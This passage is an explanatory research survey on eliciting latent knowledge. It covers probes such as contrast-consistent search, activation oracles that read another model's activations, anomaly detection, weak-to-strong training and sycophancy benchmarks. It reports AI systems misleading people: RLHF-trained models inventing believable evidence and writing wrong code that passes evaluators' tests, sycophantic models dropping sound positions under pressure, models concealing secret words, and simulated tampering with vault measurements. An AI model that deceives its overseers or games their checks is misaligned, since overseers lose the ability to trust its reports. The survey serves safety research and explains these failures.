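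The problem is hard when "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's internals. A researcher then has to consider long interpretations, which can themselves create the structure the researcher is looking for. For example, an interpretation might simulate a person and label the result "diamond". To reject it, the researcher needs a rule for choosing between interpretations. The rule might test whether an interpretation fits with interpretations of other parts of the model, or whether it builds the concept from scratch. Penalties and consistency checks serve the same purpose for reporters. Christiano and colleagues think that a complete set of such rules would be a plausible solution to ELK, because developers could use it either as a loss or as a recipe for automated interpretability.

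### Contrast-consistent search

A linear probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers usually fit the weights to labeled examples, so a probe can learn to repeat the labelers' mistakes, just as a reporter can.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that either a clear-cut statement or its negation is true, but not both. The researchers expected few other features in a language model to be consistent in this way.

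For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS creates one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and records the model's activations for each. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then fits a probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability *p* of being true and the "No" text a probability *n*. The loss for each pair is

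[*p* − (1 − *n*)]² + [min(*p*, *n*)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always answered 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term requires the smaller probability to be close to zero.

Averaged over five language models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own outputs, adjusted for their bias toward particular answers, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe with access to the correct labels scored 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result suggests that a probe can find correct answers the model doesn't give. It is weaker evidence that the model was imitating mistakes, because a prefix of correctly answered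 questions had a similar effect, so the model's accuracy may have dropped only because the prompt was unfamiliar.

The method had two possible advantages over training on human answers. Training without labels doesn't reward the probe for copying labelers' mistakes, and because the probe reads activations, it might find the truth even when the model's outputs repeat human errors. But the loss doesn't distinguish truth from belief. Suppose the thief has taken the diamond from the vault, the photo covers the lens, and the question is whether the diamond is still there.

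| What the probe reads | *p* (diamond there) | *n* (diamond gone) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, always answers 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nothing, rejects every statement | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the diamond is there | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the owner would think so | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An owner who thinks the diamond is there also thinks it isn't gone, so a probe for her belief passes the test just as well as a probe for the truth. If she were only 80% sure, a probe that copied her exact probabilities would have a loss of 0.04, but one that rounded them to yes or no would still have a loss of zero.

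### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this holds for any yes-or-no property of the questions. However the questions are split into two groups, a probe has zero loss if it gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, and the "No" text the opposite. They also proved that, with a slightly corrected loss, one can turn any CCS probe into one that gives any other set of answers without changing its loss. The theorems don't show that training would find such probes, or that a linear probe could represent them. Which probe training finds depends on inductive bias, as with the two reporters.

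In their first experiment on what CCS finds in practice, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Probes on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word every time.

The second experiment is closer to the human simulator. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion from her on whether the review was positive. CCS and two other methods that use no labels learned to predict her opinion, and predicted the review's actual sentiment poorly. On a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

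In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. The prompt only showed that she identified topics correctly except when the topic was a company, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given. They did well on the other topics, so they had not failed to learn the task. The other methods usually gave the correct topic here.

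Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe in the second experiment might detect only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, rather than represent her opinion. The third experiment is harder to explain this way, because the probe had no stated opinion to match.

Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. They expect that adding more consistency requirements would exclude features like "Banana" but not the beliefs of simulated people.

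A related weakness is that CCS depends on which features are most prominent. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and the method implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, that difference was often something else.

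### Models that lie to Bob

To test probes, researchers need a model whose outputs are wrong and whose knowledge they can check. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models by training eight language models on each of 12 datasets. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In a dataset on judging sums, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. In another, Bob took the largest city in a region to be its capital.

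The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The correct answer and the answer the model is about to give differ only in Bob's prompts, so a probe could have learned to read either one during training.

Mallen and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best probe closed 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

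In the harder test, probes trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions were applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's. On average, the untruthful baseline scored 0.53 and the truthful ceiling 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, closing 75% of the gap between them. Four of the seven probes used contrast pairs, the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question.

| Probe | Labels? | How it chooses its weights | Share of gap closed |
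|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | Yes | Best fit to the labels | 75% |
| Difference in means, contrast pairs | Yes | Average for true examples minus average for false ones | 72% |
| Difference in means | Yes | Same, from the prompt alone | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Best fit, from the prompt alone | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | Averages, adjusted for the spread around them | 60% |
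| CCS | No | Consistency and confidence | 54% |
| Top principal component | No | Direction in which the pairs' differences vary most | 54% |

The probes without labels did even worse when they trained on all the examples, including Bob's hard ones. CCS fell to 15% and the principal-component method to 36%. This weakens the case for CCS, because a method without labels is meant to learn from questions nobody can answer. However, when CCS worked on Alice's questions, it rarely switched to predicting the model's output on Bob's.

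Probes in the middle layers of a network tended to give the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore tested probes on the kind of questions they had been trained on, and used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer. A developer could use this rule without knowing the answers to Bob's questions.

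These experiments are good evidence that a model can still represent the truth when its output is false. They don't separate the truth from what a labeler believes, because Alice is right on the hard questions too. A probe that read "what Alice would say" would score perfectly. A real overseer would be right on the easy questions, like Alice, but wrong on some of the hard ones. Training on Alice's correct answers also taught each model the relevant facts in human terms, so the probes didn't have to translate unfamiliar concepts.

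### Asking a second model

A probe answers one fixed question. In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed activation oracles, which are more flexible and close to the original idea of a reporter. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four models of different sizes, starting each from a copy of the model whose activations it would read.

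The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder words. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation from the other model to the oracle's own internal state. If *h* is the oracle's state there and *v* is the activation, the new state is

*h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

where the bars stand for length. The formula keeps the direction of *v* but gives it the same length as *h*, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers without separate adjustments.

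The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about the other model's instructions, such as what tone it should adopt. Others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. The rest asked the oracle to predict the words just before or after those that had produced the activations, a task that requires no human labels. Training took only ten hours on one high-end graphics chip for a model with eight billion parameters.

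Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that hide something. Twenty models had learned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal activity. Other models followed instructions hidden in a code and kept them secret. On these, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models with this kind of extra training.

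A known weakness of this approach is text inversion, where an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer by reasoning about that text. Like human simulation, this would fail in the vault whenever the footage is misleading.

To test for text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a sentence with a person's name. An oracle that read the activations had to name the person's favorite food, sport or country of origin, none of which was in the text. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles therefore read something beyond the text, though not reliably. They also guess often and don't indicate when they are unsure, because they were never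 trained to express uncertainty.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that text inversion still makes the oracles hard to evaluate, and proposes improving them with better conversational training data, activations from several layers at once, and a stronger injected signal. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes information present in the activations from information an oracle can put into words, and describes oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts after further training. So an oracle may answer that nobody has tampered with the camera even when the activations contain the information that someone has.

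Researchers have also begun to ask oracles directly about a model's beliefs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to find out whether a model believes it is being tested or in real use when the model's own words don't reveal this. The researchers ask the oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They put the two options in both orders and average the results, since an oracle may favor whichever option comes last. They also repeat the question with activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network.

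Like a reporter, an oracle could learn either to report what the model knows or to predict what a person would say, because people supply the training labels for questions like "Is this statement true?" The tests with secret words show that an oracle can report what a model conceals, but they don't include cases where people are mistaken and the model's internal state is right.

### Is there a belief to read?

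Probes and oracles both rely on the assumption that the model has a definite belief to find. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have questioned how far that assumption holds for language models. According to a summary by Farquhar and colleagues, the pair's 2023 paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reports that CCS sometimes learns features that don't correlate with the truth, and argues that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found the truth. Friedl and colleagues cite the pair's later work when they warn that an AI system may not have interpretable beliefs. If it doesn't, developers can't directly reward it for reporting them.

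Some of the experiments illustrate this worry. The models that had learned the invented biographies answered more than 80% of open questions about them correctly, but did little better than chance when Karvonen and colleagues rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. It is unclear whether such a model believes that Maria Silva's favorite food is pizza. Farquhar and colleagues found that probes on Chinchilla gave more accurate answers about common misconceptions when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally, which shouldn't matter if the probes were reading a settled belief.

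Farquhar and colleagues reply that they want access to whatever in a model's weights causes it to make consistently successful predictions, and that they don't need to settle whether the model "believes" anything. Christiano and colleagues similarly treat a feature as evidence of knowledge because it tracks an event and helps the model predict. Friedl and colleagues use "knowledge" in its everyday sense and represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment.

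Mallen and colleagues' results support this reply in one setting. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. So the right answer was nearly as easy to read when the model was about to give a wrong one.

But showing that a useful feature exists doesn't show whose belief it represents. The vault's predictor has to track what really happens to the camera, whereas a language model predicts what people write, so Alice's opinion may help it as much as the truth does. The reply is more convincing for a predictor of physical events than for a model trained only to continue text. In the language model, researchers might find many sets of beliefs, with no fact about which set is the model's own.

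### Why the answers are consistent

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about looking inside the model to find out why a reporter's answers are consistent, rather than to search for the diamond. They admitted that the idea was vague.

People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. The direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor itself contains the relationship. For example, the predictor might have one neuron for each time, with a strong connection between them. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for an explanation of the footage that people would find consistent. A clever reporter might find another way to be consistent, but its answers would then often be consistent because it had reasoned about what training requires.

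Christiano and colleagues use "reason" to mean roughly a way of verifying that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest reason, which they call "just because", is to run the whole model on many inputs and check. The strong connection between two neurons would be a much shorter reason. They considered training a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, then favoring simple reasons, or reasons that depend on the predictor and not on the reporter. Nobody had a definition of "because" that would make the second option precise.

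They also suggested a more principled test. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the person and the predictor are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter matches up the parts of their models correctly. The test measures how many times more likely the reason would be if *H* were true than if the reporter were random. Suppose only one reporter in 1,000 satisfies *H*, and the reason is 100,000 times as likely under *H*. The odds in favor of *H* then rise from 1:999 to about 100:1. With a human simulator, the search for a consistent story would produce consistency whether or not *H* were true, so the ratio would be close to one and the odds would hardly change.

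### From reasons to anomalies

In 2022 Christiano proposed a related method, mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether an output that looks normal has its normal cause. It doesn't require anyone to translate the predictor's concepts. In the trusted cases, the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. When a photo of the diamond covers the lens, the predictor forecasts the same picture through different internal computations, and a detector could flag the case without describing what happened.

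Mallen and colleagues tested a simple statistical version. They ran probes at every layer on Alice's easy examples, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the outputs, and measured how far new examples lay from its center. With the best probes, a random hard example from Bob lay farther from the center than a random hard example from Alice about 95% of the time, even though the detector had no examples of Bob's behavior to learn from.

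A developer would also have to decide how large a distance should raise the alarm. This may be difficult, because honest answers to unusually hard questions can also look different from answers to easy ones. A large distance shows only that something has changed inside the model, and the change might have nothing to do with tampering.

The Alignment Research Center looked for a more exact account. It described one stage of its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended. It also published a paper on backdoors, hidden changes that make a model misbehave on particular inputs.

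By late 2025 the Alignment Research Center's work centered on what it calls the matching sampling principle. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes this as a conjecture that anything one can estimate by running a model on random inputs can be estimated at least as well from the model's internal structure. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes the change in the center's work. The visitor had found ELK sensible as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments on current models.

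Running a model on many inputs is the "just because" reason described earlier. Suppose a network opens the vault only when two independent conditions hold, and each holds for one input in 1,000. Somebody who understands this can multiply the two probabilities and conclude that the vault opens for one input in a million. Testing 10,000 random inputs would have only about a 1% chance of catching even one such case. A good structural explanation can therefore reveal rare behavior that testing would miss.

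The Alignment Research Center has developed the theory on small networks with random weights. In 2026 it announced a public contest to improve its estimation methods for these networks, and reported general methods that compete with sampling on several related problems. A network with random weights has no knowledge of diamonds to elicit, so this work is still far from solving the SmartVault problem. In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet", and plans to use the explanations to detect and address misalignment.

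The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how this might eventually make AI safer. Developers would estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, using a method the model couldn't fool, and keep training it until the estimate was acceptably low. This requires a mathematical function that scores how good an outcome is, and the function may have access only to the model's outputs. In that case, a plan to tape a photo over the camera lens could still score well. The agenda lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional component, for determining whether outputs look good "for the right reasons". The SmartVault would need that component if the function could score only the camera footage.

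## What language models learn from fallible judges

In theory, training could produce a human simulator. To find out what it produces in practice, researchers train language models on judgments that contain known mistakes, then compare the models' answers with the truth. A model that simulates its judge will repeat the judge's mistakes, while one that has learned to give true answers will correct them. But a repeated mistake is evidence of simulation only if the model could have given the right answer, because a model that knows no more than its judge will make many of the same mistakes anyway.

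### A weak model as the judge

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judge with a small language model. Their models were related to GPT-4, and the largest had used about ten million times as much training computation as the smallest. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, many of which it got wrong. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. To estimate the best the student could have done, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels.

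Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct labels − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, the student on 80, and the copy trained on correct labels on 90. The student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and that copy, while a perfect simulator of the supervisor would recover none of it. To see how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student repeated, one also needs to know how often the two agree. If they agree on 84 questions, they are both right on 67 and both wrong on 17, so the student repeated 17 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes and corrected the other 13.

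| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

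Students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting. But they often agreed with the supervisor at a rate noticeably higher than its accuracy, which is possible only if they copied some of its mistakes. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about another 5 percentage points of the gap on that task and 15 on the language questions, but finding the peak requires the correct labels.

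Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This does not contradict Friedl and colleagues' theorem, in which a perfectly capable agent copies every mistake it can predict, because the theorem describes the end point of training and these students saw limited data. Burns and colleagues expect that a student with unlimited data would imitate its supervisor perfectly.

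They also reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. On some of the question sets, it made little difference or made the results worse.

Training a student model on a weak supervisor's flawed labels can make correct answers easier to recover from the student's internal state. Linear probes fitted to correct labels were right 72% of the time on the original models and 78% of the time after the models had trained on those flawed labels. A student may therefore learn to give some wrong answers while its internal state represents the right ones more clearly.

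### When the judge is easy to predict

How much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes depends on how easily it can predict them. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same number of mistakes but different patterns. When the mistakes were random, the students did not learn them and often kept improving throughout training. When all the mistakes were on the longest questions, the students learned them much faster than they learned a real supervisor's mistakes.

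In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to each question, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". On average, the student recovered 0.2% of the gap with ordinary training and 4.6% with the confidence term, compared with roughly 20% and 80% on the original questions. This large drop doesn't show that the student worked out what its supervisor would believe, because it could copy the supervisor just by repeating the stated opinion.

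Burns and colleagues take the result as a warning that their main experiments may make training on flawed labels look safer than it is. Language models learn from human writing, so they are likely to become very good at predicting what people think, but nothing in the students' earlier training taught them to predict a smaller model's mistakes. Copying a human judge may therefore be easier than copying the judges in the experiments.

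Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give this idea a mathematical form for students that learn in a simple linear way. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it is able to represent and filters out the rest. For the main kind of student they consider,

student's error = error it would make with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent

In two of the cases, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest error. If the same holds for large language models, a person who makes a few easily understood mistakes could be a worse teacher than one who makes more mistakes of an unfamiliar kind.

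Li and Cai also construct two situations in which the questions and all the supervisors' labels are identical, but the truth differs. Learning from the first supervisor makes the student better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. No number of supervisors' labels can tell a developer which situation applies. A limited number of correct labels can, but the developer lacks correct labels for hidden tampering.

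With more training, a student model can also go from correcting its teacher's mistakes to copying them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites language-model studies in which adding more teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the stronger model should avoid excessive training. Both findings fit Marty and colleagues' account of simplicity, in which a larger dataset makes it worthwhile to learn more complicated patterns, including patterns in the mistakes.

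### Correct labels for easy cases

Burns and colleagues also tried something like the ELK report's baseline of training only on easy cases. They trained models on easy chess puzzles with the correct moves and tested them on puzzles of all levels. The models improved on average, including on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language questions, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the full range of difficulty.

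The poor results on hard puzzles don't show that the models were simulating a judge, because no judge made a mistake that they could have copied. The models may not have known the right moves, or training may have pushed them toward the kind of move that solves easy puzzles. So when a model fails to generalize from easy cases to hard ones, that failure alone doesn't show what it learned instead of the truth.

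*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) presents a test in which the evidence can be misleading. One of its four datasets is based on the SmartVault. Each example is a short program that creates a vault with a diamond in it and then runs code written for a protector and a robber. The three measurements taken afterward are the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has altered the functions that report the shine and the contents. All three measurements then indicate that the diamond is in the vault, although it is gone.

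The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right about the diamond, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted programs, all the measurements showed the diamond in the vault and it was there. In another 10%, the measurements showed it there but it was gone. The researchers knew which programs belonged to each group, but the training methods could use only the measurements.

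Each method's score was the chance that it rated a random real success above a random fake one. A model that had learned only to predict the measurements would tend to rate the two alike, and so would score about 0.5. In the vault dataset, four methods did better than training the model on the trusted cases or on all the measurements. One of the four trains a probe to recognize failed tampering, using cases in which the measurements contradict one another, and then uses the probe to flag successful tampering that looks similar inside the model.

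This method also did best on a set of stories about AI systems with a profit target, in which some of the systems deceive the auditors instead of making the money. Several probes trained on the trusted stories did clearly worse than chance, scoring faked profits above real ones. A probe that simulated the auditors would not do this, because the auditors reported a profit in both kinds of story. The probes had apparently learned some property other than real profit or the auditors' reports, and it was more common in the fakes. On a dataset of programs that may pass their tests and still be wrong, none of the special methods clearly improved on the simple ones, and the models did poorly even when trained on the correct answers.

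The benchmark shows that training on trusted cases can fail, and that a model's internal state often contains enough information to do better. The researchers themselves wrote the attempts to tamper with the vault, so the successful and failed ones had much in common. In the hardest case the Alignment Research Center describes, undetectable tampering need not resemble the detectable kind, so a method that learns from failed attempts would have little evidence of what successful tampering looks like.

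### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then train the first model to get high predicted ratings. This method rewards a model for winning approval, whereas the weak-to-strong experiments train it to imitate labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes answers more accurate or only more convincing.

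The models were trained either to answer questions about long stories, by choosing between two answers and arguing for their choice, or to write programs. After the models had been trained, 35 people with experience of reading tasks had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers used two kinds of reward, one from a model that predicts how people judge such answers and arguments, and the other from a model of people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because the researchers had noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

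| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests even when it was wrong. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

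These results looked like strong evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the model that gave the rewards received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it against the story. The model being trained received only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

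Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with general preferences as the reward. They gave both models the full story, used a newer language model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed at about 50%. When they used the newer model but removed the stories again, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They ran no new tests with human evaluators and didn't repeat the other reading experiment or the programming one. In the programming experiment, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

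In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic. They point out that popular training software also cuts off long texts, and that people with little time can't check every answer against a long document. The second point is a reasonable argument for limiting what the judge sees, since ELK also concerns a judge who can't see everything, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model being trained. A model that wasn't given the relevant passage can't withhold what the passage says, so its persuasive arguments show what approval training does to a model that lacks the relevant information.

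In the corrected experiment, the judge could now check the answers, so it isn't a test of ELK either. It does show that approval can lead a model toward the truth when the judge has the evidence. Neither team's reading experiments paired a model that had read the whole story with a judge that hadn't, which would be the combination closest to the SmartVault. The programming results come closer, because the evaluators could overlook faults in code the model had written itself, but the results don't show whether the model recognized those faults.

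### Describing the judge, or doing without one

In the arithmetic experiment described earlier, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* told the model how suggestible its judge was. This reduced wrongful agreement from 47.9% to 21.6% and raised average accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%, although the model learned to follow the descriptions in only six of the nine runs.

The original model's rate of wrongful agreement was already 47.4%, so the baseline's figure mostly reflects a habit from before this training. If the levels of suggestibility were spread evenly over their range, accepting a wrong sum earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so a model with no description of the judge had little reason to change. A model with accurate descriptions could learn to reject wrong sums whenever the stated suggestibility was below 100%, and at zero it only had to keep rejecting them.

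A successful model wrongly agreed more often as the description made the judge sound more permissive, which is how a good evaluation simulator would behave. The method may improve the answers by giving the model a better judge to simulate, without making it report its own view. In arithmetic, simulating that judge and reporting its own view would produce the same answers, because a judge who can't be swayed accepts only correct sums.

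The experiment on political articles is a further reason for caution, because the original model was more even-handed than every trained version. The original model also refused 8.7% of requests, compared with 0.5% after training with accurate descriptions. Claude models produced both the slanted training articles and the grades, so the grader may have favored a familiar style. A developer who could leave out the slanted articles would have done better to do so, but the method is meant for cases where no unbiased training data exists.

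Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoid asking a judge whether an answer is true. They adapt peer prediction, a method for getting honest answers from a crowd when nobody can check them. Several models answer the same question, and a small "expert" model estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after it sees another's. The model whose answer the expert has just seen then earns

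log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

If seeing the answer raises the expert's estimate from 50% to 90%, the reward is about 0.59 (using natural logarithms). If it makes no difference, the reward is zero. The idea is that the truth helps to predict what others say, including their likely mistakes if the expert understands the question.

The researchers took an eight-billion-parameter model that earlier malicious training had made less truthful and trained it to prefer answers that earned high rewards. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than training on the verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter judge. In separate tests, judges did worse than chance at assessing deceptive models five to twenty times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a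 hundredfold.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that honest answers are an equilibrium if all the models start from the same beliefs about what others will answer. No model can then gain by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. The result holds approximately for large, varied groups whose beliefs differ. But other equilibria can exist, and human simulation may be one of them. If every other model answers that the diamond is safe whenever the footage looks good, "yes" predicts their answers better than an honest "no". The experiments started with a model that had been made dishonest, placed among other participants, so they don't show what would happen in a group of human simulators.

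Direct training in honesty has also produced mixed results. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests it for comparison on Qwen3.6-27B, using training examples from a different model. The best version scored 0.864, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding an instruction to be honest about its intentions, thoughts and motivations raised the score to 0.884, still very slightly below that of a separate trained observer.

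### Sycophancy in leading models

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight widely used models give in to a user over a longer conversation. An AI system plays the user, who presents a claim or plan and pushes for agreement over five messages. For example, a team leader might insist that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, without evidence of intent. Another AI system reads the whole conversation and checks, among other things, whether the model changed its position without a good reason or gave praise that the facts don't support. The main test of sycophancy has 390 scenarios.

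The models' failure rates ranged from 26.2% of the scenarios (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), and five of the eight models failed in roughly half or more. The most common fault was giving up a sound position under pressure, and 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply. The models never failed by refusing to change their minds when the user supplied good evidence. These rates overstate how often an ordinary user would encounter the problem, because the researchers wrote two versions of every scenario and preferred one on which a DeepSeek model had failed.

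An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. The instruction supplied no facts about the scenarios, so ignorance can't explain most of the original failures. The models could have given a better answer but gave a more agreeable one. The instruction also made their responses colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to respond properly to the user's feelings in 41.8% of the scenarios designed to test this, up from 5.5%.

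Pulipaka and colleagues reduced both problems with a more detailed instruction, which they had tuned to their own scoring rules. They know of no established way to remove sycophancy during training, and they cite work in which carefully filtered data still produced it. An instruction is a weaker remedy because it changes how a model behaves in one conversation but not what the model learned in training.

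### From sycophancy to the human simulator

These results may be an early form of the failure that Christiano and colleagues predicted. Students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes, and recovered almost none of the gap when the question included the supervisor's verdict. Leading models adapt their answers to the person they are talking to, although they can do better when asked. As models get better at predicting people, they will learn human mistakes more easily, so both problems could grow.

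However, sycophancy is weak evidence for the specific mechanism, because a sycophantic model responds to pressure or a stated opinion, while a human simulator ignores what a person says they want to hear. In the example of the missed deadline, a human simulator would report that intent is unproven because a careful person would conclude the same. Sycophancy does show that a model's answer can depend on its audience even when its knowledge stays the same, which makes human simulation more plausible.

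The more hopeful reading is that language models mostly generalize toward the truth and copy mistakes only when the mistakes are simple or very common. Students trained on flawed labels usually did better than the labels, and larger students copied fewer mistakes. Approval training improved accuracy once the judge could check the answers. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how this could happen, in which the strong model already has relevant knowledge from earlier training and the weak labels bring it out. On this view, a judge mainly has to show the model which question to answer, and needn't get every answer right.

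But a model can do better than its judge without reporting the truth. The students in the weak-to-strong experiments were trained on an enormous amount of human writing. A student that learned to answer as a well-informed person would could correct most of a small model's mistakes and score nearly as well as one that reported the truth. In the SmartVault, it would still be a human simulator, but it would simulate someone better informed than the person who supplied the labels. Similarly, a sycophantic model that improves when told to be accurate may be simulating a careful person, who could have given the same answers.

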